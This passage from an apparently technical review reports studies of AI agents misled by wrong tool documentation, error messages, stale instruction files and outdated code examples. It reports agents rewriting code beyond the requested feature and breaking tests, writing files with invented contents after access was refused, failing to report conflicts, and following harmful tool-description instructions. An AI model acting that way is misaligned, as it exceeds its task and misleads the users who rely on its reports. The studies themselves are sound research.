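| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 63.1 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.5 | 62.1 | 63.9 | 61.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63.8 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 57.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.1 | 47.1 | 47.6 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.4 | 48.7 | 52.9 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.3 | 61.1 | 62.6 | 58.3 |
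| InternLM2.5 7B | 55.6 | 50.2 | 52.2 | 49.3 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 63.2 | 57.1 | 61.8 | 58.1 |

For every model except GPT-4o, removing the parameter descriptions hurt more than removing the tool descriptions. A model can often infer a tool's purpose from its parameters, but it can infer little about a date's format from the tool's purpose. The differences are small, though, since two points correspond to about four tasks. Two models also did slightly better with no descriptions than with only the parameter descriptions missing.

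Larger models completed more tasks but depended on the documentation about as much as smaller ones. Without any descriptions, Qwen2.5 lost 4.8 points at the small size and 5.1 at the large one, while Llama 3.1 lost 5.8 and 5.0. These models are now old, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

A loss of a few points on the benchmark seems inconsistent with 88 failures in 88 attempts. One reason for the difference is that the benchmark averages over hundreds of tools, and many parameters are easy to guess from their names, while Li and colleagues chose a vocabulary that wasn't easy to guess. The scoring may also have missed some failures. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had completed each task, and it could easily have accepted a plausible answer from a call in which the server had ignored a filter.

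A second experiment inserted a faulty call into a run and measured how often the agent still finished the task. Larger models recovered better when the fault was an empty or misnamed parameter. With a wrong parameter name, the small Llama 3.1 model lost 15.4 points and the large one lost 6.5. Size hardly helped when the value was wrong, as Qwen2.5 lost 13.6 points at 7B and 13.0 at 72B. A missing or misnamed parameter often causes a visible error, but a call with a wrong value tends to return an ordinary-looking response, and the agents usually carried on from it. GPT-4o was an exception and lost only 2.4 points.

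Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of missing and false text in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*. They took 600 successful runs for each of four models and edited the tool documentation. When they removed the descriptions of required parameters, GPT-4o-mini used values that departed from the user's request in 15.8% of runs, no more than the roughly 20% they saw after harmless changes such as different capitalization in the names of returned fields. The rate was 26.0% when they substituted descriptions from unrelated tools and 49.0% when they changed the stated data types. Removing descriptions mainly made the model leave parameters out, which may at least cause an error.

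The high figure for data types shows that models follow a schema even when it is wrong. Moving a constraint from prose into the schema makes it enforceable, but developers still have to keep it accurate, and the audit of MCP servers by Peiran Wang and colleagues suggests that many don't.

### Checking a response that looks like success

If an API publishes an accurate list of its parameters, the harness can check each call against the list and reject unknown names. In the test with the misnamed filter, Dip and colleagues found that this check alone cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.0% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 70.8%. It worked because the error was in the guide, not the published list. The check doesn't help when the guide names a parameter correctly but gives the wrong format for its value. When the guide gave the wrong date format for the nature database iNaturalist, every answer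 was wrong despite the check.

The harness can catch some of these failures with extra queries. Suppose a catalog holds 100 samples from Germany and an agent requests a count of those that are lung tissue. The harness runs a second query to count those that are not lung tissue, and the two counts should add up to 100. If the server ignores the tissue filter, both queries return 100, and the sum of 200 shows that the filter was not applied.

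Warning a model about the fault often didn't stop it from giving a wrong answer. On a benchmark with faults of this kind, the seven open-weight models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs without any check and in 70.1% when the harness attached a warning to the suspect count. Many of them mentioned the warning and reported the number anyway. When the prompt also allowed them to answer that the count couldn't be determined, wrong answers fell to 18.2%, though the worst model still gave them in 59% of runs. Among the GPT-5.6 models, the warning alone cut Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% but left Terra's and Luna's above 50%.

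Wrong answers on the open-weight models fell to 1.7% when a harness withheld the suspect count and accepted only counts that had passed the check, mostly because the agent then declined to answer. Correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the check can detect a wrong count but can't correct it.

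## How agents act on error messages

When a server rejects a call, the agent usually learns why from an error message, which serves as documentation for that failure. The message gives a cause and often a next step, such as "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth". A developer or a coding agent can run that command in a terminal, but a chat assistant that can only call the tools of its connected servers can't. The server receives the same request from all three, so it can't determine which of them will read its reply.

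Mehan points out in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026) that a failed MCP result has an error flag but no standard field for the cause, the repair, the time to wait or whether repeating the call is safe. MCP leaves this advice to free text. Mehan induced 21 failures on ten live servers. The fields that software can read without interpreting language identified 18 as failures but never gave the specific cause, while the text gave the cause in 19. None of the messages indicated whether it was safe to repeat the call. Mehan avoided triggering timeouts and half-finished writes, the cases where an agent most needs to know whether repeating the call is safe.

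### What servers tell the caller to do

Many MCP servers are thin wrappers around web APIs whose makers expected developers to read the error messages. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) examines 3,001 error messages from the source code of 150 widely used servers. Nearly all give a cause, and 949 also include a next step for the caller. About half of those steps (477) are correct only under conditions the server can't check, such as which tools the caller has or whether it is logged in. OpenAI's Codex agents labeled the messages using a written codebook, so the counts based on those labels are best treated as approximate.

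Error messages about credentials are the most likely to be written for a human reader. Of the 67 next steps they give, 62 require a terminal command, a configuration change or a visit to a web page. For 12 of those 62, the server also offered a tool that could have fixed the problem. For the other 50, an agent limited to the server's tools could only report the problem to its user.

Rate limits cap how many calls a client may make in a given time. Of the 30 next steps for rate-limit errors, 20 are instructions to wait and retry, such as GitHub's "Wait before retrying." None of the 30 includes the name of the call to repeat.

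### An expired login

Xu and Wu then tested what agents do with such steps when their own tools could fix the problem. They took tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which Faghih and colleagues also used. They replayed each task up to a chosen call, made that call fail and saved the state of the simulated services. A model then received one of six error texts and continued from that state. It could make up to eight calls with the task's tools and had no terminal, browser or clock. A trial counted as a recovery only if every service ended the turn in the state produced by the benchmark's reference solution, regardless of what the agent reported.

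The 168 scenarios cover seven failure types, with 24 scenarios each: a value in the wrong unit or format, a missing field, the wrong tool, an expired login, a missing resource, a missing permission and a rate limit. Five OpenAI models ran every combination three times with high reasoning effort, for 15,120 trials.

In one expired-login scenario, the agent logged in to a ticket system earlier in the conversation, but the session has expired and `create_ticket` fails. To recover, the agent has to call `ticket_login` with the same credentials and then retry `create_ticket`. The table gives the six texts for this scenario and, for each, the average recovery over all 24 expired-login scenarios and all five models.

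| Error text | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|
| "Operation failed." | 61 |
| Cause alone: "create_ticket rejected the call: no authenticated session exists." | 82 |
| Cause, then "Please re-authorize to continue." | 84 |
| Cause, then "Call ticket_login first." | 84 |
| Cause, then "Call close_ticket first." (wrong advice) | 81 |
| Cause, then "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth" | 45 |

Including a terminal command in the error message nearly halved the agents' recovery rate. Agents that received the command did worse than those told only "Operation failed.", even though they had the login tool and the credentials throughout. A developer would have run the command and carried on, but most of the agents that failed ended the turn.

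The message that named the login tool worked little better than the one that stated only the cause, so most of its advantage over the original message comes from no longer sending the agent to a terminal. Agents did make fewer tool calls when the message named the tool, averaging 2.89 per trial instead of 3.25.

The effect of the command differed a lot between models. This table gives the recovery rate of each in percent, with the loss in percentage points:

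| Model | Cause alone | Terminal command added | Loss | Login tool named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 58 | 18 | 85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92 | 57 | 35 | 89 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85 | 46 | 39 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75 | 6 | 69 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83 | 57 | 26 | 88 |

Astra is the largest GPT-6 model and Luna the smallest. When the error message included the command, Astra failed to make the repair in 68 of 72 trials. In 48 of those, its final message left the repair to the user, for instance by asking them to sign in again.

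Xu and Wu's conclusion that more capable models lose more depends heavily on Astra. With the command, the other four models all recovered in 46% to 58% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 were level with the command, but Sol lost about twice as many points because it had done better without it. The evidence that Astra lost more than GPT-5.5 is much firmer, with a difference of 51 points (95% interval 29 to 72).

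### Rate limits and refused permissions

The wording of an error message hardly mattered when the agent's own call was at fault, such as when it was missing a field. The agent could look at its call and see what to change, so its recovery rate with every message stayed within four percentage points of the rate with "Operation failed." The wording had large effects when the cause was a rate limit or a missing permission, which the agent couldn't see by looking at its call.

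When agents hit a rate limit, they recovered in 59% of trials after the message "Operation failed." but in only 5% when the message gave the true cause. Adding "Wait before retrying." left recovery at 6%. The agents had no way to wait, and most ended the turn without another call. When the message instead said to wait a few seconds and named the call to repeat, recovery rose to 88%.

That last figure is probably too high for real services, because the simulated service enforced no wait and an immediate retry always succeeded. On a real service, an agent that follows the same advice but has no clock may retry immediately and get the same error.

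Stopping can also be the right response to a refusal. In the missing-permission scenarios, the service rejects one tool until the agent logs in again. No agent recovered when given only the cause, and naming the login tool raised recovery to 53%. But outside a simulation, a refusal often means that someone hasn't authorized the action, and the agent should report it. Xu and Wu acknowledge that stopping is consistent with the HTTP standard's guidance on such responses, but they score an honest report to the user as a failure.

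In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) asked a coding agent to fetch data from a service that refused access and to write a result file. With the model Qwen3-8B, the agent made 7.7 requests on average and wrote a file anyway in 33% of runs, necessarily with invented contents. With Qwen3-32B, it wrote one in 50%. When the software running the model added a note that the error couldn't be fixed and the user should be told, the agent made one request, reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The test used only six tasks per model, but a made-up result could do a user far more harm than a request to sign in again.

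### Why Astra stopped

Xu and Wu attribute Astra's result to "literal compliance". On their account, newer models give written instructions more weight. Astra therefore treats the terminal command as the fix, can't run it and passes it to the user, while older models more often ignore the command and log in.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in skills and files such as AGENTS.md, and that unclear guidance in a skill may make it pause early. Provencher's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra*, an OpenAI developer blog article that Xu and Wu cite, adds that Astra may stop where the user would have been happy for it to continue.

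However, other results from the same experiment suggest that Astra doesn't obey every written step. Xu and Wu also added impossible steps to errors about the agent's own calls, and average recovery hardly changed. For a missing resource, the average across five models was 98% with or without the step. If Astra's recovery had dropped by 69 points there too, that average would have fallen by about 14 points, so Astra must usually have ignored the step and corrected its call. These results better fit a narrower version of the explanation, that Astra follows the message when it has little other evidence about what went wrong.

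Astra's training to stay within its authorization may also explain the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra may have read a terminal command as a sign that the login belonged to the user. The message "Please re-authorize to continue." didn't lower the average by a comparable amount, so mentioning authorization wasn't enough on its own to stop Astra. Both explanations predict that Astra will hand over the login, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

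Xu and Wu also cite two studies of other models, which give limited support. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on processing documents that contained stray notes, such as one about the output format. Without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66% for the smallest model to 38% for the largest. But reasoning improved the largest model's results, and Astra ran with high reasoning effort. *When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models more often followed harmful instructions in tool descriptions, but it tested older models such as GPT-4o. In both studies the models acted on text they should have ignored, whereas Astra stopped working.

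The evidence for other companies' models is even weaker. Xu and Wu did not test any Claude models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5, but describes early stopping as rare.

### Rewriting the step or removing it

The developer of an MCP server can rewrite the next step in an error message as a call to one of the server's own tools, which every caller can follow, even without a terminal. For the expired login, agents used slightly fewer tokens when the message included the rewritten step than when it gave only the cause. For the rate limit, the rewritten step raised the average from 3,098 to 5,409 tokens per trial, mostly because agents continued the task.

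An error message can name a login tool only if the server has one, and few of the surveyed servers that needed one did. A rate-limit message can always name the tool that just failed, but advising the agent to retry it risks duplicating an action. In the experiment, the service rejected an order before processing it, so repeating `place_order` was safe. If a call times out after the order has gone through, the same advice can produce a second order. Woo and colleagues recommend limiting retry advice to calls that only read data, are known to be safe to repeat, or go to a system that removes duplicates. The developer also has to update the message if the tool's name changes, or the step it suggests becomes stale.

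Agent developers usually can't edit other people's servers, but they can remove the suggested next step from an error message before the model reads it. Xu and Wu had GPT-6 Luna delete every sentence about what to do next and keep every sentence about what went wrong. On the messages with the terminal command, this raised the average recovery rate from 45% to 82%, and Astra's from 6% to 75%. Where the deleted advice had been correct, recovery fell by less than two percentage points.

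This filter cost nine cents to run on all 949 survey messages with a next step, but it was less precise on these real messages than on the experiment's tidy ones. Xu and Wu judged that the next step could be separated from the cause in 764 of the survey messages. The filter removed the step from 752 of them but left the rest of the text unchanged in only 548.

The filter also deletes useful advice. For a rate-limit error, it would remove the instruction to call again, and results for messages that gave only the cause suggest that recovery would fall from 88% to about 5%. A coding agent would lose a command it could have run, and a chat assistant using a server with no login tool would lose the command its user needs. Xu and Wu therefore recommend the filter for credential errors on servers that offer a tool to fix them. They didn't test it on hostile text, such as error output that names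 an attacker's package.

When a tool call is missing information that only the user can supply, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool specification lets the server respond with a form, such as one asking for a GitHub username. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer, so the process doesn't rely on the model to interpret an error.

Woo and colleagues built software that classifies each error as temporary, correctable or permanent and adds a matching sentence of advice in a new user message. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark. The software gave correct advice on only 29.8% of ToolMaze's visible errors, wrong advice on 3.9%, and none on the rest.

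The position of the advice mattered as well as its wording. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after 95% of permanent errors when it received the original error message. It stopped after only 2% when the software deleted the failed call from the conversation and put the advice in the user's earlier message. It stopped every time when the failed call remained and the same advice followed in a new message.

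## What agents do when project instructions are out of date

An agent reads a project's instruction file before it starts work, whereas it sees an error message only after a call has failed. One stale line in the file can therefore affect every task that anyone on the team gives the agent.

### How instruction files fall behind the code

If a programmer renames a function but misses one of its callers, a compiler or test will usually catch the mistake quickly. Nothing checks the project's instruction file in the same way, so the old name can stay there for months. Even companies that build coding agents have this problem. Xu and Wu found that for 24 days after someone deleted a document, the AGENTS.md file in the repository of OpenAI's Codex CLI still contained an instruction to update it.

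It's hard to measure how common stale instructions are because a program can't check whether most lines are still true, so researchers have counted things that are easier to observe. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) examined 441 private repositories from 27 companies and found that developers never changed 73.8% of the AI configuration files after first committing them. Only 217 of the repositories had any such files, which included tool settings and agent definitions as well as instruction files. The histories span about 14 months, and an unchanged file may still be correct.

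Popular open-source projects seem to edit their files more. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) looked at the instruction files of 100 such projects. In 24 of them, nobody had changed the file since creating it, although all 24 projects had stayed active and two had more than 1,500 later commits. Another 31 files had 11 to 20 commits each.

Frequently edited files can still be inconsistent. Dos Santos and colleagues confirmed 16 cases of contradictory instructions. In the inkline project's file, new components belonged in `packages/ui/components` according to one section and in `packages/components` according to another. This could easily happen when someone adds a new rule and leaves the old one in place. The other defects were less serious: 58 files repeated rules that formatting tools already enforce, 42 had 200 lines or more, 29 included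 specialized procedures that belonged in a skill, and 14 pointed to other documents without explaining what they were for. But these defects make a file longer, which leaves more lines to keep up to date.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, came closest to measuring staleness itself. They ran DOCER, an existing program that looks for outdated names in README files, on a random sample of 356 public repositories with instruction files. DOCER counts the name of a function, script or path in an instruction file as stale if it was in the code when the team first committed the file but no longer is. In the dagu project, for example, a CLAUDE.md file referred to a function, `runDAGs`, that was no longer in the code.

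DOCER flagged at least one name in 82 repositories (23.0%). It flagged only 230 of 18,048 references (1.27%), and the typical affected repository had one. When one of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged names, 32 were stale, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. The method also misses names added in later edits, and it can't assess a line that names no code, such as a rule about error handling. Treude and Baltes therefore present the 23% as a sign that such checks are feasible, not as a precise estimate of how many repositories are affected.

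### When the code has moved to another convention

If a team switches from `print` to Python's logging library but forgets to update the line "Use print() for progress messages" in its instruction file, an agent adding a feature will find one convention in that file and another in every module it opens.

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with conflicts like this one. Each had working modules, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Building the feature involved four or five choices, each between a convention the existing code used consistently and a different one the instruction file prescribed. There were 16 kinds of choice, including how to store money and how to signal errors. For each kind, the code and the instruction file swapped conventions in some projects, so a model's general preference for logging over `print`, say, couldn't explain the result.

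Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) built each feature twice with only the project's instruction file and twice with an extra sentence in the user's personal instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. In the runs without the extra sentence, 90.1% of the choices followed the stale project file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither.

| | Claude Code | Claude Code, with sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI, with sentence |
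|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Claude Code noticed the conflict between CLAUDE.md and the existing code almost every time, but usually followed the file anyway. In one final reply, it listed four existing modules and wrote that their conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Money and configuration were the only areas where it departed from the file in more than half of its choices. For money, the reason may be that a program that stores amounts in two different ways soon produces wrong totals.

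Codex CLI seldom mentioned the conflict, and in 20 runs it changed the code to match the file. These rewrites removed a median of 198 lines from nine files. In a project called kanbanlite, the code defined the columns of a task board as an enumeration, a fixed set of named values, while AGENTS.md called for plain string constants. Codex CLI replaced the enumeration, so the project's original tests, which import it by name, could no longer run. The original tests failed in 17 of the 20 rewrites. A user who asked only for a new feature would have ended up with a broken program because of an outdated style rule.

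The extra sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to list each inconsistency in its final reply. With it, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped, even though the stale file was still in the context, unchanged. Xu and Wu attribute the original behavior to models learning to give lower priority to tool output, which is how they receive the code.

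A user can add this sentence once, without knowing which lines are out of date. But the instruction file was the outdated source in all 40 projects, so following the code was always right. When a team is halfway through a migration, the file may describe the new convention while most of the code still uses the old one. An agent that followed the sentence would then write more code in the old convention.

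In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found even stronger obedience. They wrote ten engineering rules in a file called STYLE.md and set up the existing code to contradict either four or all ten of them. In all 39 trials, across two harnesses, the agents followed the written rule wherever the code contradicted it.

At first the written rules described good practice, so the agents might have been writing sensible code regardless of the rules. Mohammadi and colleagues ruled this out by putting poor practice in the file and good practice in the code. The agents followed the file, storing money as floating-point numbers, which causes rounding errors, and using timestamps without a time zone. The tasks also told the agents to reread the standard, so their perfect compliance is less surprising than it would be if they had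 only loaded the file at the start. Xu and Wu's prompts contained only the feature request, so their 90.1% is the better guide to ordinary use.

### When the file names a path that has moved

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of stale line, using real examples. They searched active repositories for lines that named a path the maintainers had since moved, and found three that met all their criteria. The first was a test command in pyflow, a tool for analyzing Python programs. The second was the location of a source file in cog, which packages machine-learning models. The third was a procedure for adding a component to aghub, a project written in Rust. The maintainers had edited the three instruction files 2, 13 and 4 times, respectively, since the paths moved, but had not corrected the stale lines.

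The researchers introduced 22 small bugs into the projects and asked Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to fix them. For each bug, they left the line stale, corrected it or removed it, and kept everything else the same. The table shows how many of the 732 runs included an attempt by the agent to use the old path.

| Line in the instruction file | Left stale | Corrected | Removed |
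|---|---|---|---|
| Test command (pyflow) | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Procedure for adding a component (aghub) | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a source file (cog) | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

In pyflow, AGENTS.md gave `pytest tests/ifds` as the command for one group of tests. On July 14, 2026, the maintainers moved those tests to `tests/analysis/ifds` without updating the command. For one task, the researchers created a bug by negating a condition. Sonnet found the bug with a search, read the code and fixed it with one edit. It took the same three steps whichever version of the AGENTS.md line it had.

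The difference came when Sonnet checked its fix. With the corrected command, it ran the tests once and finished after four tool calls. With the stale command, it ran pytest on a folder that no longer existed, so no tests ran. Pytest exits with an error in that case, but Sonnet had piped the output through `tail`, which prints only the last few lines of a text. By default, a shell reports only whether the last program in a pipe succeeded. `tail` did, so the call counted as a success. The printed text did show that no tests had run, and Sonnet needed two more attempts before it had tested its fix.

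In 64 of the 80 runs with the stale command, at least one call ran no tests, and Claude Code didn't flag any of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix ran no tests. Haiku often made matters worse by also discarding the error messages.

Agents used a stale path mainly when the task led them to it. Every fix ends with running tests, so almost every run in pyflow reached the stale command. In aghub, the stale line mattered most when the bug report was vague. When the report mentioned only the general area, agents looked in the old folder in 39 of 40 runs. When it named the faulty function and its current module, Haiku still looked there in 4 of 20 runs and Sonnet in 12 of 20. As a deliberate contrast, none of the cog tasks required the file that the stale line named. The zeros for cog therefore show that an irrelevant stale line didn't distract the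 agents, but not that a wrong file location is harmless.

The agents fixed the bug in 724 of the 732 runs, with hardly any difference between the three versions of the line. Sonnet typically made 7.8 tool calls with the stale test command and 5.8 with the corrected one. Mehtiyev and colleagues detected no other difference in effort, and this one was no longer significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons. Haiku's runs varied too much to show whether the stale command added work.

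Agents seldom told users about the outdated paths. Of the 133 runs that used an old path, 130 found the right one, usually by searching the repository, but only 21 mentioned the mismatch in the final reply. None of those replies proposed correcting the line, and no run in the experiment edited an instruction file. The agents had been asked only to fix a bug, so leaving the documentation alone was defensible, but it means the next session starts with the same wrong line.

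### Why agents recover from a wrong path but not a wrong convention

Both studies tested Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code. In one, the outdated line determined how the new code looked. In the other, it added at most a few tool calls.

When an instruction depends on a missing folder, the agent eventually gets an error or an empty result and has to find another way to finish the task. But an agent can follow a stale convention to the end and still deliver a feature that runs. For example, `print` still works after a team has moved to logging. Claude Code mostly kept to the old rule even when it reported the conflict.

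The studies also measured success differently. Mehtiyev and colleagues counted fixed bugs, while Xu and Wu examined which conventions the new code used. If Xu and Wu had looked only at test results, Claude Code would have scored perfectly without the extra sentence. Evaluations that check only whether tests pass would miss both the wasted calls in pyflow and the wrong conventions.

A stale instruction can do more damage when it names something obsolete that still exists than when it names a missing path. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes building a 108,000-line multiplayer simulation with Claude Code, supported by 54 documents written for agents. One document, the combat system specification, still referred to character statistics that the project had replaced. The old fields were still in the code, so an agent connected the damage calculations to them. The result looked correct,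 and only testing revealed the mistake. Vasilopoulos recalls at least two such incidents in 283 sessions, but this is one developer's experience, not a measured rate.

### Correcting a line or deleting it

Correcting a stale line worked better than deleting it in both experiments that compared the two. In Mehtiyev and colleagues' tasks, no agent used an old path after the researchers corrected the line. After they deleted it, agents still looked in the old aghub folder in 20 of 80 runs, apparently because they inferred from the code's structure that a folder with that name would exist. In pyflow, Sonnet needed an average of 7.8 tool calls with the command deleted, the same as with the stale command, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

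Mohammadi and colleagues compared the same options for coding conventions. The existing code always used the better form. Agents wrote that form in 100% of decisions when a written standard agreed with the code, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard required the worse form. Deleting an outdated standard is therefore better than keeping it, but it recovers only a third of the decisions, because agents often don't pick up a convention from code alone. Xu and Wu's agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices when given a one-sentence instruction to do so, even with the stale file still present. The two experiments used different projects and conventions, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an explicit rule to copy the existing code may work better than deleting the outdated standard.

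Deleting a line is riskier when it holds a fact the agent can't find elsewhere. In another of Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments, eight groups of files each depended on a secret number, and the researchers withheld some of the numbers. Each missing number caused only the four tests that relied on it to fail. When all eight were missing, Claude Opus reported in every trial that it was blocked, but GPT-5 in Codex CLI never did and wrote incorrect code instead.

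There is also little support for removing instruction files altogether. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied open-source projects that had adopted coding agents as their first AI tool. Code complexity rose by about 53% in projects with no committed AI configuration and by 27% in those with one. This is only a correlation. The projects with configuration files were more popular and active, and their teams may have been more careful.

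Some lines should be deleted because the model they were written for has been replaced. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026) describes logging agent mistakes in a personal repository for six weeks and adding a rule or an automatic check after many of them. One rule told agents to read the newest entry in a decision log first, after an agent had quoted a decision that a later entry reversed. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi restored the old repository and gave Sonnet 5.5 the same task, it read the newest entry first in all three runs with the rule and all three without it. Three runs can't establish that the rule is useless, but thirty such replays took only ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

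### Finding stale lines automatically

Paths are the easiest part of an instruction file to check. Treude and Baltes point out that their comparison uses an ordinary text search, so a team can run it every time someone changes the code. Mehtiyev and colleagues suggest that the harness could flag missing paths when it loads the file, though they didn't test this. Either check would have caught the stale command in pyflow, but not "Use print() for progress messages", because `print` is still a valid function. Simple checks are therefore best at finding the stale lines that agents usually work around, and miss those that agents follow.

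A language model can check a wider range of statements. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had Claude models audit a copy of the repository that contained 47 known stale statements. Sonnet 5.5 found about half of them in a single run and 30 in three runs combined. At least 93% of the findings in every run were correct. But all nine runs, across three models, missed the same 12 statements. The models were much better at spotting statements that contradicted another current file than statements that only the change history could disprove. The true detection rate may be lower, because an earlier audit by a language model had found 22 of the 47, which biases the test toward statements that such audits can find.

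Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends a pre-commit check for facts that a script can compute. The repository's documents stated how many skills it had, and an agent that added a skill had to update the number everywhere. Without the check, Sonnet 5.5 left at least one wrong number in each of three runs. When the check was in place, it rejected the commit and listed the lines to fix, and Sonnet corrected them in both runs that it completed. Each check covered only one kind of error, though, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi found stale text of another kind within one to nine days of adding a check.

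Vasilopoulos used a script that runs at the start of each session and compares recent commits with a list of the files each document covers. If the code has changed and the document hasn't, the script warns the agent. This check can apply to documented conventions and designs as well as paths, but a warning shows only that a document might be stale. Keeping the 54 documents current still took one to two hours a week.

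Skills can also go out of date without any commit to the repository, because they often depend on outside services and packages. Checking every version number and web address in a skill produces many false alarms. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, give the example of a version number, which is irrelevant in a comment but essential in an installation command. Their system, SkillGuard, first has a language model decide which details the skill depends on, then checks only those. Checks without this step raised false alarms in 40% of cases where nothing relevant had changed, while SkillGuard raised none in 599 such cases.

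With the best model tested, it also found 76% of the real changes, but in that test it received a list of the changes with the old and new values. In a more realistic test on 49 real skills, it had no such list, and at least 86% of the problems it reported were real. That test didn't measure how many problems it missed.

A skill is also easier to repair when the model is told exactly what is out of date. When Fan and colleagues told a model only that a skill was stale, it repaired the skill on the first attempt in 10% of cases, compared with 78% when they told it which assumption had failed. The fuller prompt included the new value whenever SkillGuard knew it, and for simple substitutions a repair passed if the text contained the new value and not the old one. Fan and colleagues didn't run the repaired skills to check that they worked.

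## How old examples and earlier calls mislead after an interface changes

When an agent follows an instruction file to a folder that no longer exists, it usually finds out quickly. In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, agents typically needed two more calls to recover. But an agent may not notice that a code example is outdated. It can copy a complete call that once worked, fill in new values and get a response that looks like success.

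### What an example leaves out

Examples are some of the most useful documentation for an unfamiliar interface. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, on 1,670 tasks that it had failed without help. Each task involved a function that was new or had recently changed. The model solved 67.2% of the tasks with usage examples, but only 43.0% with the function's name and parameters. Hasan and colleagues found no such benefit from examples in tool descriptions, but they didn't select tasks that the model couldn't do without documentation.

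Examples alone worked less well when an existing function had changed. Adding the current name and parameters raised the success rate from 61.2% to 71.4% for changed functions, but by less than one point for new ones.

An example works only under certain conditions, which its author rarely writes down. The table shows how a change in any one of these conditions can turn a correct example into a wrong call. The first row comes from *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the next five come from *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), and the last two are invented.

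| Assumption | The example | What changes | What the old call does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Calls `scipy.histogram` | The SciPy library removes the function | Causes an error |
| Field name | Lists participants under `attendees` | The field becomes `guests` | Creates an event with no participants |
| Permitted values | Sets priority to `urgent` | The levels become `p0` to `p3` | Leaves the priority unchanged |
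| Meaning of a number | Sets priority to 1, the highest | 4 becomes the highest | Sets the lowest priority |
| Unit | Sets a length of 60, in minutes | The service now counts in seconds | Creates a one-minute event |
| Default | Replies without choosing recipients, so only the sender gets the reply | The default becomes everyone | Sends a private reply to the whole thread |
| Environment | Deletes all data at the address in a settings file, which is a test server | The file now has the live server's address | Deletes live data |
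| Permissions | Lists all customers with an administrator's key | The agent's key covers one region | Returns one region's customers as if they were all of them |

Only the first of these changes causes an error. Even when no interface has changed, an example can mislead an agent that applies it to a different interface. Xu and colleagues point out that day 0 of the week is Monday in Python but Sunday in JavaScript. In the to-do app Todoist, priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces and the lowest in others.

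### An invented example: deleting 4,200 records instead of 300

Suppose a company keeps 4,200 records in an online service, and 300 of them are archived. An old guide gives this call for deleting the archived ones:

```
DELETE /records?status=archived
```

The developers later rename the field `status` to `state`, and nobody updates the guide. The service ignores fields it doesn't recognize. Li and colleagues tried an undeclared parameter on five endpoints, and four ignored it in the same way. A user then asks an agent to delete the archived records.

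1. The agent reads the guide and copies the call.
2. The harness sends the call to the server.
3. The server discards the unknown field `status`.
4. The request no longer has a filter, so it matches all 4,200 records.
5. The server deletes them and returns a success code.
6. The agent tells the user that the archived records are gone.

The agent's report is true, but the other 3,900 records are gone too. Several safeguards could have prevented this.

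| When | Safeguard | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent writes the call | Someone corrects the guide, or the agent follows the current list of fields | The agent filters on `state` and deletes 300 records |
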